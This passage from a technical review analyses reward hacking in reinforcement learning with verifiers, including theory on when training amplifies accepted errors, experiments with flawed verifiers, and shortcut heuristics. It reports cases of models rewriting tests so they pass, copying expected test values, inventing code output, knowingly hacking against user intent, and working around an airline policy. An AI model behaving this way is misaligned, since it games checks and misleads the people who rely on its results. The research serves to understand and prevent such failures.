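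thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, discusses a milder case from a simulated airline service desk. The model helped a customer by finding an indirect route to a change that the airline's policy didn't allow directly. The benchmark counted this as a failure. When Anthropic added wording to make clear that the policy was meant to rule out every route, the behaviour stopped. Anthropic described the original solution as creative problem solving, while acknowledging that in other contexts the same cleverness could count as reward hacking.

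This defence doesn't work for the trains, because only the verifier was incomplete, not the task. The instructions asked for a pattern in the trains' attributes, and a list of names contains no attributes. The defence also doesn't cover o3's behaviour in the task with the precomputed answer. METR asked the model ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In another task, telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs.

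If the behaviour stops when the prompt spells out the intention, as with the airline policy, the original wording probably explains it. If it persists, a habit from training is the more likely cause. GPT-5 showed both patterns, since strict instructions nearly eliminated its cheating on single functions but left the rate at 54% on repositories. This test requires someone to know the loophole in order to describe it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit in their prompts, which lowered the rate for every model except one that was already low, but they expect less from the vaguer warnings that a real developer could write. General warnings can even backfire. On impossible computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6's hacking rate was 24.0% without an instruction not to hack and 31.6% with one.

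The distinction matters less during training, because a list of trains gets the same reward whether or not the model understood the task. Better instructions can make the model write fewer such lists, but only a change to the verifier changes the reward for each one.

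## When training amplifies accepted errors, and when it does not

In the idealized training described earlier, the odds of a list of trains versus a correct rule stay the same as in the base model, because both earn the same reward. But real training can turn a rare error into almost the only answer a model gives, and it can also remove an error even when it earns full reward.

### Training as a filter

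RLVR often includes a penalty, of strength β, on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model $\pi_0$. If *V*(*x*, *y*) is the verdict on an answer, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{V(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, so the odds between two accepted answers don't change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this known result as a filter and use it as a baseline for judging whether training has amplified an error.

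Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly 10% of the time, makes an accepted error 5% of the time and otherwise gives answers that the verifier rejects. With β = 1, the optimum has about 22% correct answers and 11% accepted errors. As β approaches zero, these shares approach two thirds and one third, so the model's verifier score approaches 100% even though about a third of its answers are wrong. The accepted error becomes almost seven times as common as in the base model, but is still half as common as the correct answer.

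If the verifier accepts every correct answer, filtering cannot make correct answers rarer on any problem, so a fall in true accuracy is a sign that training has done something other than filter. A rise in the share of errors among all rewarded answers is weaker evidence, because pooling problems can produce it. For example, if 80% of answers to an easy problem pass, all of them correct, and 10% of answers to a hard one pass, half of them errors, then errors make up about 6% of the accepted answers. After perfect filtering every answer passes and errors make up 25%, although the share within each problem has not changed. Li and colleagues avoid this by computing the share for each problem and then averaging. They call this average the hack fraction.

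### Why the odds move in practice

Training approaches higher reward in small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps don't preserve the odds. Suppose the correct answer, the accepted error and the rejected answer are three single responses, each with its own adjustable score. If $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities of the correct answer and the accepted error, and *p* is their sum, then under exact gradient steps

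$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

The more common accepted answer gains on the other because the model samples it, and so reinforces it, more often. If the model starts with 10% correct answers and 5% accepted errors, errors make up only about 8% of accepted answers by the time 96% of answers pass, compared with a third under the filter. If the starting rates are reversed, correct answers make up about 8% instead. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern among equally rewarded correct answers in a simplified model of GRPO, where the answer that starts out most common eventually takes all the probability.

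This drift can occur even with a single problem and a separate score for each answer. In a real network, different answers and problems share parameters, which is another source of drift.

### How the hacked share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use two quantities to analyse when training amplifies accepted errors. Acceptance, *p*, is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. The hacked share, *q*, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the model's true accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*).

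Suppose training raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.8 while *q* climbs from 0.1 to 0.6. The reward doubles, but accuracy falls from 0.36 to 0.32, and accepted errors go from 4% of all answers to 48%. Accuracy falls at any moment when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained as more answers pass. The definition of hackable rewards from Skalse and colleagues required only that a bad pair of policies exist. This inequality gives the condition under which training actually passes through such a pair.

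Whether *q* grows depends on how the three groups of answers are linked in the network. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each points in the direction that raises its group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

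Moya and colleagues call the term with *q* the hack bias. It is never negative, and it arises because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers. They call the other term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when a step that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. In the train task, for example, practice at writing valid logic programs could help a model write lists more than it helps the model write rules.

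In the example with three separate responses, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore requires a different network, in which the leakage is positive or at least too weak to cancel the hack bias.

A larger hacked share produces a larger hack bias, which can increase the share further, although the gradients also change during training and may stop the growth. Moya and colleagues simulated this in contextual bandits, which are learning problems with a single choice per prompt. Accuracy fell throughout when the starting hacked share was 0.5, while accuracy and reward both rose when it was 0.1. At 0.3, accuracy improved for a while and then declined, so an early gain in true performance may not last.

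### What the training record cannot reveal

The reward rises in all three cases. Moya and colleagues prove that even a training record containing every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient is not enough to tell the cases apart.

Suppose two training runs have the same verifier and the same random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The algorithm uses only the verdicts, so the two records are identical, and an alarm computed from the record must go off in both runs or in neither. The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem similarly paired labellings that differ only on an unseen input.

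Even when some accepted answers are known to be wrong, the record alone can't reliably identify them. For any method of labelling an accepted answer from the record, some account of which answers are correct fits all the verdicts but makes the label wrong at least half the time. A change to the training procedure that relies only on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers, because an equally consistent account swaps the accepted errors with the correct accepted answers. This limit applies to penalties for moving away from the base model, which depend on the policy and the verifier but not on correctness.

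These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every possible account of correctness, but errors can still be detected in practice. Helff and colleagues' renaming test, for example, works because it adds the knowledge that names don't matter.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues add the missing information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. If $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the errors that audits have found, the correction to the ordinary training step is

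$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}$$

The gradient gives the direction that makes those errors less likely, λ sets the strength of the correction, and $P_\perp$ removes the part that would change the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is the rate of correct answers plus the rate of accepted errors, so with that rate fixed, correct answers increase by as much as the correction reduces accepted errors. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, audits that cover every error the model makes, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the drift towards errors.

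One test used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task of replacing the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers.

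If the model had reproduced that mixture, about half its answers would have been correct under a pure filter. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

The result with a quarter of the audits matters more, because someone who can check every accepted answer could use that check as the reward. But the task was an easy case for partial auditing. The planted error always took the same form, so catching some instances helped reduce the rest. Errors in real programs are more varied, and the audits may be wrong.

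### The same error on many problems

Li and colleagues examine how training on one problem affects errors on another. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every problem, and the verifier accepts it on a fraction *u* of them. If a proportion *p* of all answers pass, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − *p* and a rejected one −*p* (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). If a push on one problem carries over equally to all the others, the net push on the wrong answer is proportional to

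$$u(1-p) - (1-u)p = u - p$$

At a pass rate of 50%, training makes the wrong answer more likely if the verifier accepts it on three quarters of problems, and less likely if the verifier accepts it on one quarter. The acceptance rate needed for an error to grow rises with the pass rate, so an error can grow early in training and shrink later. Li and colleagues' full expression weights each problem by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and by how strongly the problem's gradient is linked to those of the other problems. The expression covers only one of several channels through which problems affect each other.

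Their experiment was small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied two digits from 2 to 9, which makes 64 problems, and answered with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, which they call the universality of the error. The verifier's overall error rate stayed the same because it always accepted one wrong string per problem. They included a small share of these errors in the base model's training. The base model had an accuracy of 0.441 and a hack fraction of 0.128.

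When each problem had its own wrong string, training cut the hack fraction to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 0.974. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong string, the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and accuracy averaged 0.840. The final hack fraction varied widely across the ten runs, from 0.02 to 0.56, and in half of them it was lower than the base model's.

The upward trend with universality held for every learning rate at which training converged, but whether an error ended above or below its starting level depended on the setup. These are the changes in hack fraction from the base model:

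| Training | Different error on each problem | Same error on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimizer, learning rate chosen by reward | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |

With Adam, a standard optimizer, even an error accepted on only one problem grew in all ten runs at the two largest learning rates. Training therefore suppresses isolated errors only at moderate learning rates.

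Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network to check that shared parameters cause the trend. The effect of universality almost disappeared, and the copies kept an accuracy of 0.959 when every problem had the same error.

Universality alone doesn't determine whether training amplifies an error, and the risk is higher when the model tends to make the error where the verifier accepts it. In another experiment, each base model gave a shared wrong string about equally often on every problem, and the researchers varied only where the verifier accepted it. Training suppressed the string even when the verifier accepted it on half the problems, because the model kept giving it on the other half and losing reward. In the main experiment, the base model mostly gave the string where the verifier accepted it, so there were few rejections to suppress it.

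A KL penalty brings the result closer to the filter, which isn't always an improvement. When each problem had a different error, a strong penalty removed the beneficial suppression and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

### A few cheats in the fine-tuning data

Rewriting a test to always pass works on any problem, so it is an extreme case of a universal error. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model can do this. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 9 for a target of 24. It can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, and its reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the expression against the original problem, so they know when the model has cheated.

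Of eight instruction-tuned models trained with RLVR alone, two (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six models on worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had occasionally produced when it couldn't find an answer. At the start of the reinforcement learning, all the models still almost never cheated. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most probable next token. Qwen3-8B also cheated heavily, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero throughout.

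When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems. The contamination therefore caused the hacking in that model, and it also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from RLVR alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

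A model's resistance to cheating can depend on the share of cheats in its fine-tuning data. In tests with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached a cheating rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and roughly half when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares, but sooner at the higher ones.

Filtering could explain part of the rise, since even a rare cheat can make up most of the accepted answers on a problem the model almost never solves. But some models also stopped solving problems they could solve before, which filtering alone can't explain.

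The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with some tests visible to the model. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another language model flagged as cheating rose from 4% to 41% during training. On HumanEval, the models mostly cheated by copying expected values from the visible tests, since they had no verifier to rewrite. The flags agreed only moderately to substantially with human judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is large.

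Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that wrong rewards for improbable answers have a negligible effect on training. But the theorem applies only if the initial probability of those answers is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. An initially rare error that has little effect in a short run may therefore take over in a longer one.

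### Verifiers that err at random

Several studies find that RLVR copes well with a faulty verifier, and most of them add the faults at random. Rad and colleagues model a verifier that accepts each correct answer with one fixed probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and each wrong answer with another, the false positive rate (FPR). Youden's index is the difference,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

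and in their model of GRPO the probability *b* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. If *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows the process. If *J* is negative, they take over. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones still teaches the task, but one that accepts 40% and 50% teaches the opposite. In experiments on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, validation accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as the theory predicts.

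Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. With a given probability, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. Final scores stayed within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss somewhat larger than 1 point is possible.

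Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*, so at a noise rate ε the average advantage is (1 − 2ε)*A*. That leaves 60% of the signal at 20% noise and 20% at 40% noise. Plesner and colleagues drew fresh noise each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer could be rewarded reliably.

A persistent error doesn't average out. In the example with 10% correct answers and 5% accepted errors, the verifier at first accepts about 6% of wrong answers, so *J* is about 0.94 and Rad and colleagues' formula for fixed rates predicts complete success. As training filters out the rejected answers, the only wrong answers left are those the verifier accepts, and *J* falls to zero while a third of the answers are still wrong.

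Plesner and colleagues make no claim about persistent errors, but one of their runs is a reason for caution. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model as judge, the trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge worked much better, with a final score of 0.869, compared with 0.884 for clean training. They ran each judge only once.

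### Verifiers that repeat their errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimals. With a perfect verifier, the models went from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| random mistakes | delay |
| rejects correct answers in a common format | delay |
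| rejects all answers in English | longer delay |
| accepts answers close to the right one | plateau |
| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | plateau |
| accepts anything containing "python" | collapse to near zero |

Systematic rejections mostly just slow training, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B got past the language detector by adding repetitive words. Some wrongly low rewards may even help. Shang and colleagues prove that answers with middling reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the model is more likely to produce them than the best answer. In that case, giving them a low reward speeds up learning. The partial credit for answering 118 in the AIME experiment may have delayed training in this way.

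The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but to earn the reward for "python", models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with a given feature would have under a perfect verifier. Common features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common features with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

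The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage well. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made strictly fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the outcome was worse, probably because training pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

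Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, and the keywords worked on every problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors already present in a real set of tests. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a separate set of about a hundred per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and used the larger set to score both copies on new tasks.

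After 400 steps, the copy trained on the original tests was 0.20 percentage points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Throughout training, about 15% of its rewarded answers failed the larger tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these answers and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of things like time limits or faults in the larger tests.

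These errors seem to come from the base model. Errors later received the most reward on the tasks where the untrained model's passing answers most often failed the larger tests. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's accepted answers as among the trained model's.

The training also changed the models only a little, so the result is limited evidence about longer runs. Both copies improved by less than 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks. Errors did not grow when training continued to 800 steps either. Two other model families showed the same general pattern, but none of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

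### Which errors to fix first

Li and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because their errors differ in universality, meaning how many tasks the same error works on. A weak test for one programming task accepts wrong programs for that task only, whereas rewriting the test file works on every task. Universality doesn't apply to the random-noise studies, because their errors aren't consistently tied to particular answers. The suggestion is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured universality in Zhang's or Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. It also doesn't fit Zhang's result exactly, because errors confined to single tasks held steady in the Qwen model, whereas the multiplication experiment suggests they should decline.

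Two repairs that remove the same number of accepted errors from a verifier can lead to different accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a base model on multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted two kinds of wrong answer, one string shared by all problems and a separate string for each problem. They compared two repairs that removed equally many of these errors. Removing the shared string led to an accuracy of 0.987, and removing the separate ones led to 0.909. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 points to 38. Counting the verifier's errors would not have distinguished the two repairs, and the training reward ended at 0.973 or higher with both.

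## Heuristics learned when the verifier is correct

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes gives full reward whenever a rough rule happens to produce the right answer. Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, using two puzzles in which a program can check more than the final answer.

### Two puzzles with a single solution

In activity scheduling, the model must pick the largest set of activities that don't overlap. Here is a small example of such a puzzle:

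| Activity | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:30 | 10:00 |
| 2 | 09:30 | 11:00 |
| 3 | 10:30 | 12:00 |
| 4 | 11:30 | 13:00 |
| 5 | 08:00 | 09:00 |

The standard method sorts the activities by finish time, which gives 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. It then goes through them in that order and takes each one that starts after the last chosen one has finished, so it takes 5, 2 and 4 and skips 1 and 3. The model has to report both the list of chosen activities (5, 2, 4) and its length (3).

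In the other puzzle, the model must find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. A subsequence may skip numbers but must keep their order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest is 335, 452, 606, so the model should report rows 3, 4 and 5 and a length of 3. A reliable method is to find, for each number in turn, the longest increasing subsequence that ends with that number.

Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 puzzles of each kind, with 5 to 16 rows, and kept only those with exactly one best solution. They used different puzzle sizes for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates. In the basic version, the reward depended only on the final number.

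That number is much easier to guess than the list. Five different numbers can be arranged in 44 orders that have only one longest increasing subsequence, and in 27 of those its length is three. A model that always answered 3 would be right on 61% of random puzzles of that size without finding any subsequence.

### Better schedules, but not better subsequences

To test the models, Alam and Rastogi drew 256 answers to each puzzle and checked whether the most common one was right. This score is called self-consistency. On scheduling, it rose for both the number and the list:

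| Reward in training | Number right | List right |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| right number | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| exact list | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| partial credit for the list | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The second row is good news for outcome rewards. The reward ignored the list, yet the model became far better at producing it.

On subsequences, by contrast, the same reward led the model to stop writing out its working within a few updates and give bare answers. Its self-consistency on the length rose above the base model's, but it still rarely found the right rows. When Alam and Rastogi added a small bonus for keeping the working in the answer, the responses stayed long, but the rows were no better. Nearly all of these responses contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer.

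If the reward doesn't depend on the rows, training does little to make the model report them accurately, so wrong rows alone don't prove that it guessed the length. But the lists in the scheduling task weren't rewarded either, and they improved. Perhaps the difference is that the natural way to count activities is to choose them first, while a model can estimate the length of a subsequence without finding one.

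The answers also improved on puzzle sizes that were absent from training. A heuristic that is often right can therefore pass a test on new sizes, at least when they are not very different from those in training.

### Can surface features predict the answers?

Alam and Rastogi looked for the heuristic by trying to predict the model's answers from features of each list, such as the number of rows, how often the numbers rise from one row to the next, and the longest unbroken rise. They used a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, and tested it on new puzzles. They scored its predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

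| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| before training | −0.002 |
| rewarded for the number | 0.741 |
| rewarded for the exact list | 0.781 |
| rewarded for part of the list | 0.841 |
| rewarded for the number, with a bonus for format | 0.867 |

They take this as a sign that training amplifies heuristics. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the features are good approximations of the right answer. One is the length found by a search that keeps only the best three partial solutions at each step. A model that solved every puzzle would therefore also be easy to predict. The two models rewarded for lists are more predictable than the one rewarded for the number alone, although they found the right rows much more often. Predicting the models' *mistakes* would be a better test, since a shared heuristic should make them go wrong on the same kinds of list.

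The loss of the written working and the poor rows are better evidence of a heuristic than the regression is.

### Rewarding more of the solution, or only one step

When the reward depended on the rows, the model learned to find many more of them. Self-consistency on the exact subsequence rose from about 0.08 to 0.42 with a reward for the exact list, and to 0.40 with partial credit for each correct row before the first mistake. Scores for the length also rose, from 0.58 to 0.63 and 0.70 respectively. So the model could learn more of the task than it had learned from the answer-only reward.

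On scheduling, the models often began by listing the activities in supposedly sorted order. Even after training on lists, this order was completely right in only about 2% of cases, so Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step doesn't reliably determine the schedule. They may be right, but an imperfect order can still lead to the right schedule. In the example above, swapping activities 3 and 4 gives 5, 1, 2, 4, 3, and the standard method still picks 5, 2 and 4. For the model rewarded for exact lists, the longest correctly ordered stretch covered about half the activities on average.

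When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting, which is the first step of the method, accuracy fell to almost zero. The model gave the whole sorted list as its final answer, overlaps included. Accuracy recovered if they switched to rewarding the right number after 10 updates, but recovery was much harder after 20, and after 30 the model failed to improve even on the training puzzles. By then it probably almost never produced a valid schedule, which would leave GRPO with nothing to reinforce. A mixed reward for the number, the list and the sorting did about as well as rewarding the list, but didn't improve the sorting.

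Alam and Rastogi repeated the answer-only experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and found similar trends.

### Right answers with unsound working

Most mathematics problems have no list of rows to check, so someone has to read the working. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators do this for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards. The annotators sorted 131 flaws in solutions with correct answers into six groups. The largest group, with 34, covered steps such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 18, the model made an unproven assumption that happened to fit the problem, such as that a triangle was equilateral. All of these are heuristics in the sense used here, since they work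 on one problem and fail on similar ones.

The 21 "miracle steps" look more like recall. The working goes wrong or stops making sense, and then the right result appears. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, and for 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers in pretraining.

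On the 2024 AIME, the model reached the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries on about 58% of problems, but it did so with sound working on only 26.7%. The higher figure means very little because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would succeed on about 64% of problems in that many tries.

Larger models also make these mistakes. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the small model's correct answers had all come from unsound working. They found the same fault in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems. The study has no annotated solutions from before the reinforcement learning, so it shows that outcome rewards leave unsound working in place, but not that they cause it.

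### Training data that reverses a ranking

Shortcuts can also come from questions that are too predictable. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026; not the ImpossibleBench team) found this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* while training models in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A typical question describes someone moving an object after another character has left the room, then asks where the absent character thinks it is.

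In one popular dataset, ExploreToM, many questions ask which room something is in. If the story mentions or emphasizes a single room, that room is the correct answer 98% of the time. The remaining questions are about containers, and the last container mentioned is correct 72% of the time. Together, the two rules answer 87% of the dataset correctly with no reasoning about what anyone believes. The researchers found such rules by asking a language model to suggest them and then testing each one as a short program. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, revealed the answer. Four of the eight datasets they examined had serious shortcuts.

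They then compared three ways of training on the same data. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers. The others were reinforcement learning with written reasoning and reinforcement learning in which the model had to answer directly. These are the accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Training | ExploreToM (shortcuts) | Hi-ToM, after training on ExploreToM | OpenToM (no shortcuts found) |
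|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| supervised, answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| reinforcement, no reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| reinforcement, with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning comes first on OpenToM and last on ExploreToM, though the three methods are within 2 points of each other on ExploreToM. Scores on that dataset don't distinguish the methods, since all three learn its shortcuts. After training on ExploreToM, every model did worse on Hi-ToM than it had before training. Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, but a different one. These results are close to the situation in the screening theorem, where a cue predicts the reward so well that the intended method adds little.

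Training on OpenToM carried over better. When the researchers changed story details to flip the right answer, for example by turning "like" into "dislike", accuracy fell by 17 points for the supervised model and 8 points for the model trained to reason. In another test, models trained only on questions about what one character thinks answered questions about what one character thinks another believes. The model trained to reason scored 74.3%, and the supervised model scored 65.3%.

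It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the gains. The supervised model was not trained on written reasoning, which Zhong and colleagues justify by the cost of collecting it. Its starting learning rate was also 20 times lower, so it may have had less chance to improve. On OpenToM, reinforcement learning without reasoning did worse than supervised training. The results therefore support training with written reasoning on clean data, but a supervised model trained on written reasoning might have done just as well.

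A model trained to reason on OpenToM scored 71.0% on ExploreToM, a clear improvement on 62.0% but well below what the two crude rules achieve.

### Looking inside a Tic-Tac-Toe player

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for shortcuts in the models' internal activations as well as their answers. They chose Tic-Tac-Toe because it has only 5,478 reachable positions and a program can compute the best moves in each. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, with a reward that depended partly on whether the chosen move was optimal.

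The best of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 8.0% optimal moves to 75.6%. It also made no illegal moves in 154 full games, whereas the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160. Memorized positions don't explain the improvement. When the researchers kept some positions out of training, along with all their rotations and reflections, accuracy was 71.9% on the held-out positions and 72.9% on the training positions.

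Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the game, so a player who understands this should rotate or reflect the move to match. The model did so for 56.7% of related pairs of boards from the training set and 57.7% of pairs it had never seen. The rates were still only 60.0% and 62.7% among pairs where each board has a single best move, which excludes cases where even a perfect player might choose moves that don't correspond.

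Nagar and Tan conclude that the model doesn't use symmetry, but a rough calculation suggests this may be slightly too strong. In positions with one best move, the model finds it about 62% of the time. If its successes on two related boards were independent, it would get both right about 39% of the time and both wrong about 14%. The moves would then match in at most 53% of pairs, even if all the double mistakes corresponded, but the observed rate is 60%. The model may use symmetry a little, or some positions may be easier than others regardless of orientation.

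The model's accuracy also depended on how the prompt described the board. It was 75.6% with a description in words and 50.3% with a grid drawn in text characters.

To see what training changed inside the model, Nagar and Tan grouped positions by properties such as whose turn it was and whether the player had to block a threat. They measured how strongly each property organized the activations in a middle layer, using sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into simpler features) and a statistic that is larger when the groups are farther apart. They also trained classifiers to predict the same properties directly from the activations, with scores from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

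| Property of the position | Prominence, before → after | Readability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| how far the game has progressed | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| strategic situation, such as a threat to block | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| which boards are symmetric versions of each other | 26 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

The stage of the game became much more prominent, although the classifiers could already decode it perfectly. Strategy and symmetry did not become any easier to decode. Nagar and Tan infer that the model improved by relying more on what the prompt already states.

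The change that training made in the middle layers may have little to do with the model's better play. A player can't decide which square to take knowing only whose turn it is and how full the board is, so the model must also be using something else. To find where the model settles on a move, the researchers copied activations from one board into the processing of another with a different best move. When they did this in layer 25 of 28, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. Copying in layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

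Nagar and Tan also took their readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any working, and they acknowledge that this would miss reasoning in the text. The model did look ahead in some of its working. In one case it reasoned that its move would force the opponent to block and picked an optimal move, although it described the board incorrectly.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found similar stability in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model trained on mathematics. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training they checked, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of mistake. But accuracy on grade-school problems rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the same period, so there was little improvement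 to explain, and the earliest stage they checked was already 200 steps into training.

### What changes with larger models

Researchers can check every part of a solution to a toy task, so Alam and Rastogi could tell whether a model had found the right subsequence or only the right length. But researchers can only afford to train small models on these tasks repeatedly. A small model may learn a heuristic because it makes too many mistakes with the proper method, and a larger model might not make as many.

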